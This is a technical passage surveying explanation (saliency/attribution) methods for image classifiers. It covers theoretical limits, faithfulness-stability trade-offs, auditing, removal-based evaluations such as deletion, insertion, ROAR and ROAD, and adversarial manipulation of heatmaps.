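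They then trained ten networks on each of five tables and three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). For each data set they computed explanations for 20 examples, using ten sampled pixels per image. They moved each pixel by up to 10% of its range and tested how well the explanations predicted whether raising it raised the output, and whether the output was unusually responsive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was near guessing.

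The image results are weak evidence about heatmaps in ordinary use. People read a heatmap by regions, and a small change to one pixel barely affects most classifiers. When Bilodeau and colleagues changed a pixel by less than 1% of its range, the computed output sometimes did not change. The result for plain gradients is still informative, because the theorem does not predict it. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, so a gradient describes them over a larger range.

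*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the role of simplicity. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's answer alone left possible. By this standard, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if we know a limit on their steepness. For example, $t + 0.001\sin(5000t)$ never differs from $t$ by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −4 and 6, so we can infer almost nothing about one point from the slope at another.

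Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. For $g(t) = 3t - 2t^2$, the slope changes at a rate of 4. Someone who knows this rate and sees a slope of −1 at $t = 1$ can conclude that the function is decreasing everywhere within 0.25 of that point. The function peaks at 0.75, so no larger distance would work. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees that may be arbitrarily deep, but becomes informative if their depth has a known limit.

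Günther and colleagues recommend publishing information about the model's stability along with the explanation. They prove their results for tabular data and leave images to future work, but they note a suggestive pattern in image models. People can often interpret the gradients of models trained to resist small alterations to the image, while those of ordinary models look noisy. Measurement is still needed to tell whether a given vision model is simple enough for its explanations to be informative.

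### No method is best for every neighbourhood

Explanation methods can disagree about a prediction without any of them being wrong. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all approximate the model by a linear function over some neighbourhood of the image. They differ in which neighbourhood they use and in whether the linear function has to match the model's outputs or its gradients. The table lists six of the eight. KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear function.

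| Method | Neighbourhood | Quantity matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The image with vanishingly little noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | The image with random noise of a chosen size | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Copies of the image dimmed by every amount down to black | Gradients |
| Occlusion | The image with one part changed at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | The image with random sets of parts removed, weighted toward the original | Outputs |
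| KernelSHAP | The image with random sets of parts removed, under Shapley weights | Outputs |

Their "no free lunch" theorem follows from this. Let $d$ be the largest error, over all inputs, of the best linear approximation to the model. Any other linear function must have an error of at least $d$ at some input. So however well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood, containing that input, where its error is at least $d$.

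The best straight-line approximation to $g(t) = 3t - 2t^2$ between 0 and 1 has a maximum error of 0.25. The tangent at the input, $t = 1$, is the line $2 - t$, which is accurate near the input but predicts 2 at the baseline, $t = 0$, where the output is 0. The line $t$, whose slope is the one Integrated Gradients reports, is exact at both ends but off by 0.5 in the middle, and it rises at the input, where $g$ falls. Which line is better depends on whether the user cares about small changes to the input or the total change from the baseline.

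Han and colleagues conclude that there is no point looking for the best explanation until someone specifies the neighbourhood, and that the neighbourhood then determines the method. Their theorem does not show how bad a method is in practice, because the neighbourhood where the method fails may consist of images nobody cares about. The theorem is also uninformative when the model is linear, because $d$ is then zero. The framework does not cover Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, so it cannot help readers decide when to prefer them.

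### Why faithfulness and stability can conflict

Suppose that a faithful explanation $E(x)$ must equal the model's gradient at every image, and that a perfectly stable one must be the same vector $c$ for every image. An explanation that meets both demands has

$$\nabla f(x) = E(x) = c \quad \text{for all } x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(x) = c \cdot x + b$$

for some constant $b$. Only a linear model allows this. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, use these definitions, measuring faithfulness by the squared distance from the gradient and stability by the squared differences between the explanations of similar inputs. They add smoothness across neighbouring pixels and low complexity, and state that no explanation can be best on all four unless the gradient is constant. Even a constant gradient may not be enough. They measure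 complexity by the total size of the scores, which is lowest when every score is zero, and such a map is wrong for any model that responds to its input.

Models that are not linear allow a compromise between faithfulness and stability. The slope of $g$ is 3 at $t = 0$ and −1 at $t = 1$. If a user weights faithfulness at the two points twice as heavily as the squared difference between the two explanations, the best scores are 2 and 0. The gap between the scores is then 2 instead of 4, and each score differs from the true slope by 1. As the weight on stability grows, both scores approach 1, the average of the two slopes. The choice of weights depends on the task.

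The conflict is milder for common sensitivity metrics, which compare only images very close together. The slope of $g$ changes by 0.04 when $t$ changes by 0.01, so a faithful explanation only has to change by 0.04. When the model's gradient changes more sharply, a stable explanation has to give up more faithfulness.

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that the stability of explanations depends on the stability of the model, so a stable model has stable explanations without any loss of faithfulness. For other models, averaging over nearby inputs makes explanations more stable but can make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Farnia (2024) finds the same trade-off on standard image data sets. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness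 Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah (2025) describes a similar trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness. He attributes the grainy gradient maps of ReLU networks to the networks' reliance on fine detail, which SmoothGrad removes by explaining a smoother substitute for the model.

These results depend heavily on treating the gradient as the standard of faithfulness. For the function $t + 0.001\sin(5000t)$, SmoothGrad with noise of size 0.01 averages out the ripple and returns a slope of almost exactly 1. That slope can be far from the gradient at the point, but it is a much better guide to how the output responds to any change large enough to see. Yeh and colleagues prove that when an explanation is much more sensitive than the model to small changes in an image, its infidelity must be large for at least one slightly altered copy of that image. In that case, reducing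 the explanation's sensitivity may also make it more faithful.

A model that jumps leaves less room for compromise. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, call an explanation locally faithful if it changes at least in proportion to the output:

$$D\big(E(x), E(x')\big) \ge c\,\lvert f(x) - f(x')\rvert, \qquad c > 0$$

If the output jumps by $\eta$ under arbitrarily small changes to the image, the explanation must jump by at least $c\eta$, so it can't be stable there. The class scores of ordinary networks vary continuously, so the theorem applies mainly to explanations of the final label, which changes abruptly at the boundary between two classes. Sengupta and colleagues say the result does not rule out reliable explanations in general. They suggest smoothing the model or measuring stability away from the jumps.

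Their definition of faithfulness is incompatible with the one in the linear-model proof. A linear model's gradient is the same for every image, so it is perfectly faithful under Tadesse and colleagues' definition. It fails Sengupta and colleagues' condition because the model's output changes from image to image while the explanation does not. Integrated Gradients meets that condition on a linear model, since its scores grow with the distance from the baseline. A claim that faithfulness and stability conflict is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition of faithfulness it uses.

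### Checking explanations without access to the model

The discussion so far has assumed that the person judging an explanation can run the model at will. Patients and job applicants usually can't, and a company may have reasons to give them explanations that make its model look good. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study what an outside auditor could establish from a set of ordinary cases, given the model's decision and the company's explanation for each.

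Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat an explanation as a simple classifier together with the region around the input where it is supposed to match the model. An auditor wants to estimate what fraction of explanations disagree with the model on too large a share of their region. This requires other cases that fall inside each region. If the smallest region contains a fraction $\lambda$ of all cases, the paper gives an auditing procedure that succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. It also proves that with far fewer cases, any procedure will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations.

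For images, $\lambda$ can be extremely small. In one of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 100 dimensions, as in a grey picture of 10 by 10 pixels, an explanation with such small coverage would require about $10^{47}$ cases. The spheres are artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect real photographs to pose the same problem. SmoothGrad, for instance, describes the model on noisy copies of one picture, a region that would contain almost no other natural photographs.

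The analysis leaves out Shapley methods because it is unclear what region they describe. It also assumes that the auditor has to wait for suitable cases. An auditor who can run the model can create the neighbouring images instead, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that explanations of complex models need an independent auditor with this access. Even then, a company could pass the check with explanations that match the model locally but mislead people in some other way.

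## Tests that remove parts of the image

Anyone who can run a model can test a heatmap by erasing the parts of the image that the heatmap ranks highest. If the heatmap is faithful, the class score should fall quickly. These tests have become the standard way to compare attribution methods. But erasing also damages the image, and the model may react to the damage as well as to the missing evidence. Much of the later work tries to separate the two effects.

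### Pixel flipping

Bach and colleagues tested their heatmaps on images with only two pixel values by flipping the highest-scoring pixels from one value to the other. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs. The name "pixel flipping" has stuck, although the newer procedure replaces small regions instead of single pixels:

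1. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank the squares by their scores in the heatmap.
2. Fill the highest-ranked square with random colours and record the class score.
3. Continue down the ranking for 100 squares, which cover 15.7% of the image.
4. Subtract each recorded score from the original score, and average the differences over all steps and images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve:

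$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote the average over the images. A larger area means the score fell sooner, which counts in the heatmap's favour.

Samek and colleagues used random colours because they considered a region highly relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They also ran the procedure with the squares in random order. This comparison is essential because replacing any squares usually lowers the score somewhat.

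On 5,040 images from each of three data sets, layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest area, followed by deconvolution, an older method that runs the network's layers in reverse. Several of the researchers had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, but the test doesn't use any of that method's rules. Plain gradients came last, and on one data set they did even worse than random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the classifier having learned from a different collection of photographs, which left its gradients poorly trained for these images. The gap to random order also depends on the images, because a cluttered scene has evidence almost everywhere and a random order does fairly well.

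### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two versions that most researchers now use. Deletion starts with the full image and sets pixels to a constant value, a few at a time, from the highest-scoring to the lowest. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order. In both tests, the experimenter plots the model's probability for the class against the fraction of pixels changed and calculates the area under the curve. A good map has a low deletion area and a high insertion area.

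Since the fraction runs from 0 to 1, the area equals the average probability over that range. RISE, the attribution method that the paper proposes, scores a pixel by the model's average confidence over random masks that leave the pixel visible. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, RISE's deletion area was 0.108, so the model's confidence averaged about 11% as pixels were removed. The deletion areas for the other methods were 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion. The insertion areas were 0.727 for RISE, 0.694 for LIME, 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.662 for occlusion.

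In the four-patch model $0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0d$, removing the patches in the order $a, b, c, d$ takes the output from 1 to 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under them of 0.25, the lowest possible. The reverse order gives 0.75. Only the order matters, so the shifted map (1.6, 1.3, 1.1, 1) scores as well as the correct one, as it did with correlation.

In this model, the order with the best deletion area also has the best insertion area. When one patch can substitute for another, though, an order can have the best insertion area and the worst deletion area. Suppose an image has two eyes and two background patches, and the model outputs 1 if at least one eye is visible and 0 otherwise. A map ranks the left eye first, then the background, and the right eye last. Its insertion area is 0.875, the best possible, because the left eye alone is enough for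 the answer. Its deletion area is also 0.875, the worst possible, because the output stays at 1 until the right eye is removed. Insertion measures whether the top-ranked patches are sufficient, while deletion measures whether the model can do without them.

Text researchers use a similar pair of measures, called sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and that each can conflict with infidelity.

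According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), maps that pick out a few regions sharply score better on deletion, while more diffuse maps score better on insertion because they add useful secondary information early. The paper treats deletion as the better test because its first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion from a black canvas starts far from it. This choice favours the paper's own method, which does best on deletion.

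Another option is to remove pixels in both orders. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) sets the 196 patches of a vision transformer's input to zero one by one, first from most to least important and then in reverse. The score is the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, and a larger difference is better. On ImageNet, the paper's method, BiCAM, had the best score, 0.382 against 0.369 for AG-CAM. With only the most-important-first order, where a smaller area is better, AG-CAM would have won, with 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165.

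### Choosing what replaces the pixels

Every version of the test needs a baseline, and every baseline has side effects. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that restoring an oval region on a plain canvas can lead a classifier to predict "balloon", because the region's sharp outline is evidence that the original photograph didn't contain. For insertion, they start from a blurred image, which makes such outlines less visible. They don't use blur for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, and its confidence would hardly fall.

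These reasons are sensible, but they are about making each test work smoothly. Petsiuk and colleagues also mention that blur gave every method a higher insertion score, so the areas under the curve are comparable only between maps tested with the same baseline on the same model.

Shanklin and colleagues argue more generally that a test of faithfulness depends on three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which responses support the explanation, and how to combine the results. The definition of faithfulness doesn't settle these choices, so the tester has to justify them by the purpose of the explanation. In the hospital with the scanner mark, for example, the tester wants to know how the model would treat a scan without the mark. It is sensible to replace the mark with the empty corner of a scan from another machine, because the model has seen such corners.

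Most users of heatmaps don't have such a specific question and can't find a natural replacement for every region of a photograph, so their altered images will be unlike the training data.

### How much of the drop is damage

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of the intact photographs correctly got only 0.5% of the altered ones right. They then trained new networks of the same design on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

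A steep deletion curve is weak evidence that the erased pixels mattered. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels ranked highest by gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients. Without retraining the model, accuracy fell fast for all three methods, so they all appeared to work.

### Retraining on erased images

ROAR ("remove and retrain") lets a network adapt to erased pixels before the test. For each attribution method, it computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the 10% of pixels ranked highest with the average colour, and trains five new networks from scratch on the resulting images. It then repeats the process for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels. Removing the pixels that a good method ranks highest should reduce the new networks' accuracy the most, so lower accuracy indicates a better method.

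The best-known methods did poorly. On ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random choice of pixels at every level. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the model. SmoothGrad was no better than random either. Ranking pixels by the squares of their scores, which ignores the sign, raised the three basic methods slightly above random. The only methods that did much better were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

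Later experiments found a similar split on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Accuracy fell much sooner with Grad-CAM and several other methods.

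Retraining changes what the test measures, however, because the heatmaps explain the original network but the accuracy comes from a new one. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the data set. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference, and argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the model didn't use those pixels or other pixels contain the same information. For example, if a network relied entirely on a dog's left ear, a correct heatmap could still score badly on ROAR because the new network would learn to use the right ear.

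An artificial example in the same paper shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. All 16 features in the data share a source of noise, and only four contain information about the label. Hooker and colleagues test the worst possible ranking, which places the 12 uninformative features first. A linear model's accuracy falls quickly as they remove those features without retraining, but if they retrain the model, its accuracy stays level until they begin to remove the four informative ones. They conclude that ROAR correctly identifies the ranking as bad.

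That conclusion is right about the data but questionable about the model. A linear model fitted to such data gives weight to the uninformative features, because subtracting them cancels the shared noise. Removing them brings the noise back, so the original model depends on them. A faithful explanation of that model would assign them some importance, but ROAR would score it lower for this.

### When the shape of the hole gives the answer away

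Retraining also gives the network a new source of evidence because, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted, it can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) explained how this happens and measured it in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

Suppose a network is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good heatmap highlights the object, so the tester erases the highlighted pixels and retrains the network. The object is gone, but the network can still use the position of the hole to get the answer. Accuracy stays high, so the test gives the heatmap a low score even though it highlighted the right pixels.

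In general, let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the erased pixels, and $x'$ the image after erasing. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Rong and colleagues show that

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the test should measure, the information about the class in the surviving pixels once the mask is known. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add once the erased image is known. With a fixed fill colour, the mask is visible in the erased image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

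The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the black-and-white masks, with no pixel values from the images. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

To fix this, they fill in the missing pixels less conspicuously. They assume that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four at the corners. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all of them together. They add a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the exact averages. A network they trained to spot filled-in pixels made almost no errors when the pixels were filled with a fixed colour, but many more with this method.

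Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods in several ways and calculated the rank correlation between the results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Averages of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
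| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with the fixed colour, changing the order of removal could reverse a method's ranking. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, the one combined with SmoothGrad ranked worst when the most relevant pixels were removed first and best when the least relevant were removed first. With the new filling method, it ranked best in both orders.

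Since retraining now made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped it. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds for one attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. ROAD also uses the original model to classify the altered images, which avoids the objection that ROAR tests a different network. Some disagreement between the two orders remains. Rong and colleagues don't consider this entirely a fault, since a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

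### A preference for smooth maps

Statistical reliability and agreement between tests don't prove that they measure faithfulness, because the tests may share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found such a bias in both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred finished heatmaps without using the model or the image. This can't add information about the model, so it shouldn't improve a map's score. But across three data sets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, one kind of blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. A second smoothing filter improved them in 74 and 76. Many of the gains were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive.

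The shape of the holes explains this. When Song and colleagues erased a random half of the pixels in photographs of birds, a retrained network identified 71% of the species correctly. When they erased a single random rectangle of the same total size, it identified only 28%. A large block can hide a bird that would still be recognisable through scattered holes. Neither choice depends on the model, yet the rectangle is far better by ROAR's standard because accuracy falls further.

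They also prove that a map's ROAR result can improve when the map loses all its information about the model. For example, images might have two pixels, each black or white at random, with the colour of the first as the label. Some models rely on the first pixel and others on the second, and the original maps correctly mark the pixel each model uses. When a map marks the second pixel, erasing that pixel leaves the first, so a retrained network can still read the label. If every map marked the first pixel instead, the maps would be the same for every model and contain no information about any of them. But erasing the first pixel always destroys the label, so the ROAR result would improve.

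This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. Part of their advantage may come from the shape of the holes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports a small test of this idea, in which smoothing alone brought its own method's maps level with Grad-CAM. A fair comparison should therefore include a blurred version of each map, or a random map with holes of similar shape.

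### Removing patches from a transformer

In a vision transformer, a tester can remove a patch by blocking all attention to it, because patches exchange information only through attention. The other patches and the class token then receive nothing from it, and the tester doesn't have to put a black or blurred square in its place. This doesn't work in a convolutional network, because its filters need a value at every position.

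In September 2026, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared this technique, called attention masking, with three kinds of replacement on breast MRI scans. The model classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The researchers removed patches from 116 test scans in steps of 5%. The replacements were black, white and the darkest value in each scan. Because the scans had been rescaled, the researchers could set black and white at ten standard deviations below and above the average, outside the range of any test scan. The table gives the deletion areas for random order and three methods, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout is attention rollout weighted by the gradient for one class, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

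| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM is barely distinguishable from random order, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, Grad-CAM does far better, with an area of 0.336 against 0.512 for random order. Grad-CAM's area hardly changes between the two tests, so the gap comes mainly from random order, whose area is only 0.355 with black patches. A three-class model that ignored the scan would average about 0.333 on this scale, which suggests that a few black patches anywhere were enough to ruin the prediction. When that happens, no map can do much better than random order.

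*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* concludes that fixed replacement values make explanation methods look similar to random order. Its results support this for black, but much less for the other two values. Filling patches with the darkest value in the scan separates Grad-CAM from random order almost as well as attention masking does. The main problem seems to be extreme values, so a tester who has to use a fixed value can reduce the problem by choosing one that occurs in the images.

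The paper also reports that the ranking of methods depends on the type of removal. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places, but their scores differ by at most 0.01, well within the margin of error. There is much stronger evidence that the removal technique determines whether good methods can be distinguished from chance. All of this evidence comes from one task and one model, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

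The same experiments show that deletion favours class-specific maps. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes raised its area under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475. Attention rollout, which is class-agnostic by design, scored 0.413. Deletion tracks confidence in one class, so a map made for that class has an advantage. Comparing ordinary Grad-CAM with rollout therefore partly measures this advantage, as well as how well each method reflects the model's reasoning.

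Even with attention masking, classifying an image with most of its patches missing may also be unusual for the model. Training on incomplete inputs can prevent this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that learned by filling in masked words. For this model, a masked word is an ordinary input that means "no information here", so removing words doesn't take it outside its training data. An image classifier trained with random patches missing could have the same advantage, but this doesn't help with explaining an existing classifier.

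### Getting the right output by the wrong route

Even a perfectly clean removal test measures only the model's output. Zhang and McMillan (2025) ask in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* whether a map with a high insertion score identifies the evidence that led to the original prediction, or just pixels that can produce the same answer in another way.

This now matters in practice because researchers build explanations to score well on these tests. In *Learn to Rank*, for example, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to produce maps that optimize the areas under the deletion and insertion curves. They train it on regions of varying size instead of single pixels, partly to keep it from exploiting pixel-level shortcuts.

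Zhang and McMillan deliberately left out such safeguards. For each image, their optimiser searches for the pixels that give the highest class score when 90% of the image is missing. It then adds pixels, repeating the search with 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% missing, and averages the five masks into one heatmap. On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, these maps had an insertion area of 0.729 on VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 0.849 on ResNet-50. The best existing method scored 0.487 and 0.566.

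The maps were poor explanations. They consisted of tiny scattered fragments, and their deletion areas were worse than those of Grad-CAM. Zhang and McMillan also ran the optimiser on a completely black image, targeting each of the other 999 ImageNet classes in turn. The image contained no evidence for any of these classes, but the optimiser succeeded for 95% of them on VGG16 and 97% on ResNet-50. It arranged two flat colours, the black of the image and the colour that replaces removed pixels, into patterns that the network classified as the target class. The experiment deliberately reproduced the balloon problem for almost every class.

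To find out whether the maps depend on the original computation, Zhang and McMillan look at the channels in the network's last block of features. A channel is one of the feature maps, and VGG16 has 512 of them at this point. The measurement has three steps:

1. Run the original image and switch off the channel whose loss lowers the class probability most. Keep switching off channels in this way until the probability has fallen to half its original value. These channels supported the original prediction.
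2. Run the insertion test normally to get the area $A$.
3. Run it again with those channels switched off throughout to get the area $A_{-S}$.

The ratio of the two areas is the share of the score that survives:

$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

For instance, if a map's insertion area falls from 0.50 to 0.20, $\rho$ is 0.4. A high value means the restored pixels can produce the answer without the channels that originally produced it. Zhang and McMillan call this "pathway rerouting".

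For the optimised maps, about 79% of the score remained on VGG16 ($\rho$ = 0.793) and 82% on ResNet-50 ($\rho$ = 0.822), compared with 36% to 46% for the established methods with competitive insertion scores ($\rho$ between 0.357 and 0.457). Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 left about 99% of the score for every method, so the difference comes from which channels were removed rather than how many. The optimised maps also differed from the other methods when Zhang and McMillan repeated the test at two earlier layers of VGG16 and with different stopping points.

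ClipGrad addresses this by keeping the network's internal values close to their values on the original image while the optimiser adjusts a mask. If an adjustment would push an internal value farther from the original, ClipGrad sets that part of the gradient to zero. It does not change the network. With ClipGrad, $\rho$ fell to 0.360 on VGG16 and 0.422 on ResNet-50, and the black image produced the requested class only 0.1% of the time. The insertion areas fell to 0.512 and 0.590, still slightly above the best existing method. A looser version, which only stops the optimiser from activating units that were inactive on the original image, gave insertion areas of 0.566 and 0.626, with $\rho$ at 0.423 and 0.458.

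The experiments show that a map can get a high insertion score even if it bypasses the original computation. Grad-CAM, RISE and the other ordinary methods had much lower values of $\rho$, so the experiments don't show that these methods have the same fault. The risk is greatest for explanations optimised for the test.

Rerouting matters most to the engineer who plans to edit the network's layers. It matters less to the hospital, which only needs to know whether the scanner mark changes the diagnosis. But a map built from patterns that weren't in the scan would not help either of them, because it would describe how the model responds to the test's artificial images rather than to the scan.

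The ratio $\rho$ also has weaknesses. One variant of ClipGrad had an acceptable value of 0.424 on VGG16, but for 95% of the requested classes it could still alter a black image so that the network assigned it to that class. A low $\rho$ therefore doesn't rule out spurious patterns. When Zhang and McMillan removed patches instead of channels on a vision transformer, the optimised maps scored 0.453, slightly lower than two established methods (0.462 and 0.467), even though the optimised maps failed the black-image test. The out-of-distribution objection also applies inside the network, because switching off channels can produce internal states that never occur in normal use.

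## Tests that change the image slightly or randomise the model

Removal tests damage the image heavily, but two other kinds of test avoid this. The first changes the image so slightly that a person can't see the difference, and checks whether the heatmap stays the same. The second leaves the image unchanged, replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, and checks whether the heatmap changes.

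### Changing the map but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny changes to a photograph that alter its heatmap but not its label. Their procedure finds the change to the pixels that would alter the heatmap most, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this 300 times. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, for example 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the highest-ranked pixels, another moves the centre of the map as far as it can, and a third concentrates the scores in a region that the attacker chooses. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third version made the maps highlight a cloud above the truck, while the network's label stayed correct.

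"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, on 512 ImageNet photographs. When random noise raised or lowered every pixel by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. The overall shape of the maps stayed much the same, however, because the ranking of single pixels can change a great deal while the same part of the picture stays highlighted. Deliberate attacks had a much larger effect than random noise, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

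Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave the attacker full control of the result. They choose a target map $h^t$ and search for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $h(x')$ is the heatmap of the altered image, $g$ gives the network's outputs for all classes, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the heatmap toward the target, and the second keeps the outputs close to their original values. The experiment covered 100 photographs for each of six methods, including gradients, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. The predicted label never changed, the outputs typically moved by about 0.001, and the heatmaps closely matched those of unrelated pictures. A photograph of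 a dog received the heatmap of a cat, and another image's heatmap spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

Both attacks use the network's own gradients, so the attacker needs access to the model. A supplier who wanted to hide a classifier's reliance on the scanner mark would have that access, but would also have to alter every scan before the hospital ran the explanation method on it.

### Why tiny changes have large effects

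Both groups trace the problem to curvature, which is how fast the model's gradient changes as the image changes. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, a small change $\delta$ to the image alters the gradient by about $H\delta$. A linear model has no curvature, so changing the image does not alter its gradient map.

Ghorbani and colleagues also show why large images are easier to attack. Suppose the score depends on a weighted sum of the pixels, and the attacker moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight. In a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels with equal weights of 1/224, the sum moves by $224\varepsilon$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about $\varepsilon$. Consistent with this, the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than the ImageNet images.

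In such a simple model, the same attack would also change the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the two effects in a real network, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The direction that changed the gradient map most was roughly perpendicular to the one that changed the score most, so an attacker could change one with little effect on the other.

Dombrowski and colleagues bound how much the gradient's direction can change while the output stays constant. Images that produce the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so it turns as the surface bends. A step of 0.01 turns the perpendicular by about half a degree on a circle of radius 1 and 57 degrees on a circle of radius 0.01. For a smooth network, they prove that the gradient's direction changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the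 surface. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp kinks, where the curvature is unlimited, so the bound does not limit the change. The proof covers only gradients, although the attack also worked on the other methods.

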